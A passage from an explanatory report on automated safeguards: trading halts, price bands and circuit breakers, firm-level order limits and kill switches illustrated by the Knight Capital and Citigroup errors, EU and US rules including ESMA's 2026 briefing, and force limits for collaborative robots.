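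In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to spoof the market with large sell orders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash, changed its orders over 81,000 times and accounted for 20–29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market and had to pay about $38.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them catch others.

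An admission in a settlement is weak evidence about what caused a crash. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues also found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship with later prices. They think he is highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and find the official explanation consistent with the data.

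Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Public reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover just afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the data to improve. This is the best-known success of a short trading halt, but the pause and the labels came only moments apart, so it is hard to tell which one caused the recovery.

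### Price bands for single shares

The exchanges first responded with a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, so one typing error could halt trading in the share for everyone. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement that blocks trades at extreme prices, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

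Under the replacement, the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan, a share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan website, the band is 5% either way for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. The band for large companies' shares doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. The original version also doubled the bands around the opening, as described in WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

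Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40, so the band runs from $38 to $42, and a faulty program starts selling at 11 a.m. It fills every buy order down to $38. Lower bids may still appear on screens, but nobody can trade against them. Once the cheapest shares on offer cost exactly $38, a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute pause on every US exchange, which it can extend by another five minutes. An auction then restarts trading. If the auction price is $38.60, the new band runs from $36.67 to $40.53.

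The program therefore moves the price by $2 before the pause, compared with nearly $40 in Accenture's case. The rule doesn't switch the program off, and it can start selling again at $38.60, but the pause gives someone at the firm time to notice and act.

A band that follows the average price cannot stop a steady fall. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below its average for the last five minutes. Small delays in updating the average widen the gap a little, but the share can still lose about a tenth of its value in ten minutes without reaching a 5% limit.

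### The market-wide thresholds

The market-wide circuit breaker can stop a slide because it measures the fall from the previous day's close. It did not trigger on 6 May 2010, when it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that it should have halted trading. Regulators lowered the thresholds and based them on the broader S&P 500.

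| Fall in the S&P 500 | Level if it closed at 6,000 the day before | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | The market closes for the day |

The first two levels can each halt trading only once a day and do not apply from 3:25 p.m., because a pause that late would run into the close. In the flash crash the S&P 500 fell more than 8% below its previous close, which would have triggered the new first level.

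### Which trades to cancel

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, a threshold they set after the event. An investor who had sold at a 59% discount did not get the shares back.

Cancellation can also hurt traders whose buying helped to end the crash. Suppose a trader buys 10,000 shares at $15 in a company that normally trades at $40, then sells them at $30 as the price recovers, for a profit of $150,000. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was more than 60% below normal, but the sale stands. The trader has now sold 10,000 shares without owning any and must buy them to complete the sale. If the price is then $39, the profit becomes a loss of $90,000. Traders who expect this have a good reason not to buy in the next crash.

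New rules in September 2010 set in advance how far a trade had to be from the reference price before exchanges could cancel it. When an error affected fewer than five stocks, the threshold was 10% for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those from $25 to $50, and 3% above that. When 20 or more stocks moved together, it rose to 30%, because a broad fall may well not be an error. If a stock's reference price was $40, exchanges could cancel a sale at $35 when fewer than five stocks were affected, but not when 20 or more were.

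Price bands later replaced most cancellations. Since 2022, exchanges have generally not cancelled trades made within the bands during normal hours, so a buyer at $38 in the earlier example can be reasonably sure of keeping the shares.

### Three difficult mornings

On Monday 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares fell heavily, the main S&P 500 fund was more than 5% below Friday's close before the US market opened, and E-mini futures had reached their 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). US exchanges then imposed 1,278 halts under the price-band rule. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 327 exchange-traded products among the securities affected. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

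The safeguards had interfered with each other. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities these funds held did not start trading when the NYSE opened, because of measures meant to prevent a sell-off. Arbitrageurs normally buy a fund when it costs less than the shares it holds, but they could not tell what those shares were worth. The funds' prices plunged and hit their bands, which could then delay the recovery. A fund worth $100 that reopened at $75 with a 10% band could rise only to $82.50 before risking another halt.

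In 2017 the exchanges changed their rules so that trading in a halted share resumes only after an auction on the listing exchange. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price within the permitted range, the exchange widens the range and tries again.

The market-wide breaker first halted trading under the new thresholds in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time all US share trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the 13% threshold, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. The SEC asked the exchanges to study the halts, which led to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). In 2022 the SEC made the market-wide rules permanent with the same thresholds.

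At 9:30 a.m. on 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange's main system behaved as if the opening auctions for more than 250 shares had already taken place, because an employee had failed to shut down a backup system properly. Trading in those shares began without the auctions. Within minutes, the prices of some very large companies swung sharply, and dozens of shares were soon in price-band halts. The exchange cancelled 4,341 trades in 251 shares. The opening auction normally supplies the first reference price for a share's band, so the fault both created bad prices and weakened the main protection against them.

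### Does a coming halt speed up selling?

An investor who sees the market down 6%, and knows that trading will halt at 7%, may sell at once for fear of being locked in. If enough investors do this, their selling pushes the market down to 7% and triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience is the main evidence for the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both levels on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days,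 and its spokesman cited the magnet effect.

Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, but the speed of the second fall is hard to explain without the breaker. After the first pause, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would close the market until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is six percentage points below the first, and reaching it halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

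The American evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, a pattern known as the magnet effect. It also quoted the NYSE's reply that on three of the four days the market stabilised near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. That reply somewhat overstates the stability, because the index closed 9.5% down on 12 March. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite of a magnet effect, with traders holding back from aggressive trading just before the halts, although the federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after reopening, but that investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. It concludes that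 the halts helped to stabilise the market.

These studies offer limited evidence because they cover only four halts in ten days of one crisis. Three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening. On 16 March the index was down 7% almost as soon as trading began, so investors had hardly any time to rush to trade before the halt.

Price bands on single shares provide far more cases. In tests by the consultancy Cornerstone, described in an SEC memo, trading conditions worsened before a share hit its band about as much as they did in other price moves of similar size. Either conditions would have worsened anyway, or traders were pulling back in anticipation. The result gives little support to a strong magnet effect, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

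There is also a theoretical case for halts. The MIT centre notes that models give more support to circuit breakers when they allow for traders with different information, and cites 1991 work by Greenwald and Stein. When prices fall fast, a willing buyer cannot tell what price an order will get, and so waits. A pause followed by an auction lets that buyer name a price. On balance, the evidence favours short halts with widely spaced thresholds over designs like China's.

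### Europe and the crypto exchanges

EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, but the venues set their own limits, and there is no European equivalent of the 7% rule. Many exchanges switch a share into an auction lasting a few minutes if its price moves too far from the last one or from an earlier reference price. Some, including Germany's Xetra, keep the exact limits secret. This makes it harder for investors to rush to trade before a halt, but also harder to plan for one. The lack of a common trigger matters most when an error hits several markets at once, as in the Nordic flash crash of May 2022.

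Crypto exchanges trade around the clock, often in the same coins, and no authority can pause them all. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000. Within 24 hours exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, the largest total on record, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

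These forced closures, or liquidations, are automatic. A customer with $1,000 can borrow to hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall then wipes out the customer's $1,000. The exchange's program closes the position shortly before that point so that the exchange does not bear the loss. Each sale pushes the price down towards the next customer's limit, much as stop orders did in 2010. Bitcoin fell about 14% that day, enough to liquidate anyone who had borrowed at that ratio near the peak and not added to their deposit.

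USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed much closer to $1 elsewhere. Some customers had pledged the token as security for loans, and Binance's system liquidated their positions using the exchange's own distorted price. Binance paid these customers about $283 million in compensation.

Some exchanges also closed the positions of customers who were making money, because losing customers' deposits no longer covered what they owed. A customer who owned bitcoin and had bet against it as insurance could lose the insurance during the crash and still hold the bitcoin, much as with the half-cancelled trade.

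A pause by one exchange would not necessarily have helped, because Bitcoin would have kept trading elsewhere while that exchange's customers could not sell. A customer who has borrowed enough to hold 50 times their deposit loses the whole deposit if the price falls 2%, and it can fall that far on other exchanges during a halt of only five minutes.

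## Order limits and kill switches inside trading firms, from 2010

An exchange can pause trading in a share, but it usually cannot tell whether a firm's program is doing what the firm intended. The firm is better placed to catch errors because it has the original instruction and can check each order before sending it. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC made such checks compulsory for American brokers. Its Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers, and brokers that let customers trade under the broker's identity.

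The rule requires two kinds of financial check before an order enters the market. One adds up exposure and blocks orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The other rejects orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the broker must, with limited exceptions, have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The broker sets the limits. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

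### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to a program called SMARS, which routed orders to exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order, for example to buy 10,000 shares, and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought all the shares.

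An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if activated.

Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time so that the flag would activate only the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

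On 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30. The emails named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

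Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. Their main monitoring tool displayed positions but not the limits on them, and it produced no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volume was high, so its figures were wrong that morning. The 33 Account collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

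Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they undid the latest change, a common response to a software failure, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on those servers too, and further parent orders activated Power Peg there.

SMARS stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes. It had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from only 212 parent orders. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

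One of Knight's controls kept the price of certain orders within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. It would have done little anyway, because the main problem was the number of orders. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped much either, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders. In its review under the market access rule, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal a missing one.

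Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It was the agency's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). By then, Knight's parent company had merged with a rival, Getco.

### What an exposure cap would have saved

Knight lost about $10.2 million for every minute that SMARS ran out of control. Its unwanted positions, bought and sold, totaled $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $148 million a minute. The eventual loss was about 6.9% of that total.

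The 33 Account already had a limit of $2 million. No automatic control enforced it, so SMARS kept trading after the account exceeded the limit. The table shows estimates of what would have happened if a cap had stopped SMARS, assuming that the position grew steadily and that Knight would have lost the same percentage on a smaller position.

| Automatic cap on the position | Time until SMARS stops | Estimated loss |
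|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| None (actual event) | About 45 minutes | $460 million |

These estimates are probably too high, because Knight's own trades moved prices against it, and a smaller position would have moved them less. But a cap has to count orders still waiting in the market as well as completed trades, because the waiting orders can push the position past the cap after the program stops. Knight's position limits counted only completed trades.

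The tightest cap, a hard stop at $2 million, might have interrupted normal trading on a busy day, because the 33 Account also held positions from ordinary business. But even the $500 million cap would have avoided more than 90% of the loss. Knight could have built such a cap, since it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The SEC emphasized that Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had too few checks between SMARS, where the error began, and the exchanges. A simple comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have revealed the problem within moments.

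### The European list of controls

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders call RTS 6, is more specific than the American rule. Since January 2018, it has required firms that trade by algorithm to place five kinds of pre-trade control on their orders. The figures below are examples, because each firm sets its own.

| Control | What it does | Example for a share trading at €40 |
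|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | Rejects an offer to sell at €30 |
| Maximum order value | Rejects an order worth too much | Rejects anything above €1 million |
| Maximum order volume | Rejects an order for too many shares | Rejects anything above 25,000 shares |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a system sends | Allows 100 messages a second |
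| Repeated execution throttle | Disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times | Stops it after 500 runs, until a designated employee restarts it |

At €40 a share, a limit of 25,000 shares stops the same orders as a limit of €1 million. The share limit is still useful because it works without a price, and the price needed to calculate an order's value may be wrong or missing.

A collar catches a mistyped price, and the size limits catch an extra zero in the order quantity. Neither would have stopped Knight's stream of small orders at ordinary prices, but a message limit could have slowed it and a throttle could have ended it.

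Before an algorithm starts trading, RTS 6 also requires the firm to test it away from the live systems and set limits on its positions, its orders, and the number of securities and markets it trades. Someone appointed by senior management must review any important change, and the firm must record who made the change and who approved it. These duties address the kind of unchecked installation that caused Knight's failure. Once a year, the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages from the past six months. A monitoring tool that falls behind on a busy day, as Knight's did, should fail that test.

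While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge and a separate risk control function must both monitor it in real time. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that neither the head of the trading desk nor the IT department qualifies as separate, because the desk head isn't independent of the desk's traders and the IT department doesn't have the authority to challenge them. At Knight, the people handling the emergency were mainly technicians.

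### Who can use the kill switch

RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch ("kill functionality") that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange to which it is connected. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Without that information, it could stop one faulty algorithm only by cancelling all its orders.

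ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the regulator's answer to a question from the industry, allows a firm to combine switches and procedures across different systems instead of using a single kill switch. However, one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all of its orders, or any group of them, immediately. A procedure that lets each desk decide whether to take part would not qualify.

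The firm chooses who may use the switch, but RTS 6 requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, at all times either have direct access to it or can reach someone who does. This gives people who don't earn money from the trades a way to stop them, much as the safety professionals at Fuyao's glass plant have the authority to stop work.

An exchange can use its own kill switch to cancel a member's orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) allows this when the member asks because the member's systems can't delete the orders, when the market contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. A member may need to ask because the fault that sends out bad orders may also disable its cancel function.

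Cancelling a program's orders does not stop it from sending new ones. RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to switch off an algorithm when market conditions make it necessary. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders once would have achieved little, because SMARS would have sent thousands more within seconds.

Neither step undoes completed trades. Knight still held positions of $6.65 billion after SMARS stopped. It also ran short of the capital regulators require, and broke another SEC rule by selling shares without arranging to borrow them.

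### Citigroup's mistaken basket order, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London business to carry out a large sale of futures on the MSCI World, a global share index. A trader planned to offset part of the bank's resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next.

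At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

A failed data feed helped to hide the mistake. The field that the trader checked should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. With no price available, the system used minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued, although other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

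At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks, which reject an order outright. The rest came from soft blocks, which a person can override to send the order anyway. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with a single click. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

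| Control at Citigroup | Result on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares in one company | Rejected 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft block on baskets above $100 million | Trader overrode it |
| Soft blocks on single orders above $50 million or 30% of a share's usual daily volume | Trader overrode them |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Blocked seven orders worth about $7 billion |
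| Alerts for single orders above $25 million | Produced 284 alerts, which the monitoring desk did not escalate |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Hard block on the value of a whole basket | None in London |

The hard blocks worked as designed, but their limits were too high. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders were below the $2 billion limit and went through. A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion.

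The soft block on the whole basket did trigger, but because of the missing price its message showed only that the value could not be found. The trader therefore had to notice a warning without a number in a list of hundreds, which makes it hard to blame the failure on carelessness alone. People who regularly see long lists of warnings with one button to dismiss them learn to press it.

The damage remained a tiny fraction of $444 billion mainly because the algorithm was built to trade slowly, splitting the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The suspensions also helped, although Citigroup had weakened one of the controls that triggered them. This control suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised its limit from 5% to 15% in the turbulent market of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for the next two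 years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not usually watch orders from inside the bank. While the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the error had ended.

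The trader stopped the selling after a risk screen showed at 9:07 that the bank's position was going the wrong way and growing fast. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the rest at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, about 24 times the intended amount.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The algorithm's sales included shares in Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland, and the event became known as the Nordic flash crash. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall. Given the timing, they very likely contributed, but other traders may have added to the fall by reacting to it.

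Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

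The PRA considered the failings worse because both it and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor. There had also been earlier incidents, including one in May 2018, when a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup. This required the bank to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw only the rejected purchase and, before they understood why the limit mattered, got around it by splitting the purchase into two smaller orders. One of these entered the closing auction, and Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale and no limit on the price, which pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

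After the 2022 error, Citigroup changed the main limits within 11 days. It added a $4 billion hard block for baskets in London, cut the limit for a single company from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. None of these changes required new technology. The $4 billion block is still almost 70 times the size of the intended $58 million order, so it would not stop smaller mistakes, such as a trader adding one zero and entering $580 million. To catch those, the bank depends on the lower limits and on someone reading the warning.

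### ESMA's review and its 2026 briefing

The Nordic flash crash also led to a review across the EU. ESMA and national regulators first sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of firms. In January 2024 ESMA (2024) announced a joint review of how firms apply these controls, and the results came out in July 2025. Most firms had the controls, but their application and management of them varied widely and was "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

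ESMA followed this with its briefing of February 2026. The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why. But RTS 6 is binding, and the briefing describes how ESMA expects supervisors to apply it. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, therefore treats the briefing as a statement of supervisory expectations. Supervisors would probably question a firm that ignored it at its next inspection.

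ESMA says that firms subject to RTS 6 must have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must not get around a block by splitting the order, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018. Overriding a soft block should require a deliberate step, such as retyping the order details. Retyping "58 million" into a form that required the dollar value might well have exposed the 2022 mistake. Monitoring staff should also get an alert if several soft blocks trigger at once.

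ESMA also wants firms to check both parent and child orders, because a series of small orders can add up to far more than the original instruction. The check should compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order. This comparison would have stopped Power Peg as soon as the first parent order was complete.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, a different data supplier, changes to the kill switch, and retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. If a firm recalibrates a model every week and its typical order grows by 2% each time, the order will be 2.8 times as large after a year. To catch this, the firm has to compare the model with the last version it tested, since a comparison with last week's version would show only a 2%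 increase.

Many firms buy or rent their algorithms. ESMA holds the firm that uses an algorithm fully responsible for complying with the rules, even if the supplier knows much more about how it works. The contract should let the firm monitor, suspend or end the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise, the firm's losses in an emergency may depend on how quickly the supplier responds. The firm should also help to set the limits, because a supplier does not know how much risk each customer can bear.

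FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, has found a similar weakness. Its *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them, and some that let a trading venue set their financial limits. It also tells firms to make sure they reverse temporary changes to limits, which Citigroup had failed to do with its 15% control.

The briefing has fairly little on AI. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI specifically, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk. ESMA asks firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessments and, when setting limits, to consider the full range of signals a model might send to conventional trading software. The rules still apply when a trader approves the orders, if an algorithm has chosen their price, size or timing.

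### Which controls depend on understanding the algorithm

Limits on price, value, volume and messages check only an algorithm's output, so they do not depend on how it reaches its decisions. The same is true of capital thresholds and of checks that compare child orders with their parent order.

These controls require the firm to know every route by which its orders can reach the market and to put a limit on each one. Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's usual daily volume, but it covered only orders that went straight to the market. The mistaken basket went through the algorithm, where the same block would have cancelled all of it. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, which can leave such a gap unnoticed.

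Choosing the limit is harder, because it requires some idea of the algorithm's normal behavior. A limit that is too low blocks legitimate orders and leads traders to press for a higher one, while a limit that is too high may be useless, like the $2 billion limit. A firm can base the limit on past orders without knowing why the algorithm sent them. This works less well for a model that retrains, because its next orders may not resemble its past ones. The firm can instead start from how much it could afford to lose, which doesn't depend on the algorithm.

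Testing depends much more on understanding how a system works, because an engineer has to know which situations might break it. The engineer can work these out from a fixed program's rules, but with a learned model has to guess which ones to try. It is also harder to judge whether a change is material when nobody can say exactly what it did.

ESMA says that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. FMSB, the market participants' standards body, doubts that this is always possible and puts more weight on monitoring the output. RTS 6, which is binding, demands less than ESMA's briefing, requiring compliance staff to have only "a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate. FMSB's position seems more realistic for the most complex models. But a firm that adopts this position gives up part of the protection that testing provides,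 so it should set tighter limits on those models than on programs it can read.

A kill switch works on any algorithm, but people often want to know what is wrong before they use it, because stopping a program that is working properly costs money and can be embarrassing. Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for the cause while SMARS kept trading. A firm can avoid this delay by deciding in advance when to stop. Knight could have had a rule to disconnect SMARS if the 33 Account reached $20 million, ten times its limit. At the average rate, that would have happened about eight seconds after the problem began. If staff had then taken a full minute to act, Knight would have lost roughly $12 million, and its technicians could have looked for the fault with SMARS switched off.

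## Robots and vehicles that move among workers, from 2011

Fences and gates keep people away from a moving robot. The 2011 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 also set conditions under which people and running robots could share a space. Detailed guidance followed in 2016 in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated it after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Without a fence, a designer can either make contact harmless or make the robot slow down and stop before contact.

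### Limits on force and pressure

Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Sensors detect unexpected resistance and stop the arm, while padding and rounded edges spread the load. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives the same limits as ISO/TS 15066. The table below shows some of them. Pressure limits vary within a body region because sensitivity varies. The breastbone, for example, is more sensitive than the chest muscle.

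| Body region | Force limit when clamped (newtons) | Pressure limit when clamped (newtons per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |

A force of 65 newtons is roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg object. For a brief bump, both limits double on most of the body, though not on the head or face, because the person can move away. Designers have to keep the robot away from the eyes and throat.

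A robot has to meet both limits. A gripper that traps the back of a worker's hand with 100 newtons is well within the force limit, but if it presses through an edge with an area of 0.4 cm², the average pressure is 250 newtons per cm², which is too high. Rounding the edge to spread the force over 1 cm² lowers the pressure to 100 newtons per cm². The tool and the workpiece therefore matter as much as the arm. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* gives the example of a robot handling a knife, where guarding is still needed even though the robot's force is limited.

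A robot arm must also move much more slowly where it could trap a part of the body than where it could only bump into it. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a spring, so the highest permitted speed is the force limit divided by the square root of stiffness times mass. For the hand, DGUV gives a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the short-term force limit is 280 newtons. A free hand weighs about 0.6 kg and moves away when hit, so an arm whose moving parts act like a 10 kg weight may travel at about 1.4 m/s. If the hand is against a table, it cannot move away, and the speed limit falls to about 0.3 m/s. The arm must then also reduce its lasting force on the hand to 140 newtons.

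The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people, who reported when pressure began to hurt. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of their answers, so about three quarters of them would have felt some pain at that pressure. The limits aim to prevent injury, but a robot that meets them can still cause pain. The force limits have a weaker basis, a review of 180 publications. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact tests to check the force limits and the doubling for brief contact.

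Designers measure the contact with a device that imitates the stiffness of the body part. DGUV recommends inspecting the robot every year, since worn brakes or a new program can change the result. It also wants a trapped person to have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

### Slowing as a person approaches

Large or fast robots cannot meet the contact limits, so they have to stop before anyone reaches them. Under speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two fields. The robot runs at full speed until someone enters the outer field, slows steadily as they come closer, and stops when they reach the inner one. If the inner field ends 1 metre from the robot and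 the outer one at 2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

The minimum distance is the one for a light curtain plus the robot's own travel:

S = K × T + D + Z + V × R + L

K (the person's speed), T (the total time to stop) and D (the allowance for a hand's reach) are as before, and Z here covers errors in measuring positions. V is the robot's speed towards the person, R its reaction time, and L the distance it covers while braking.

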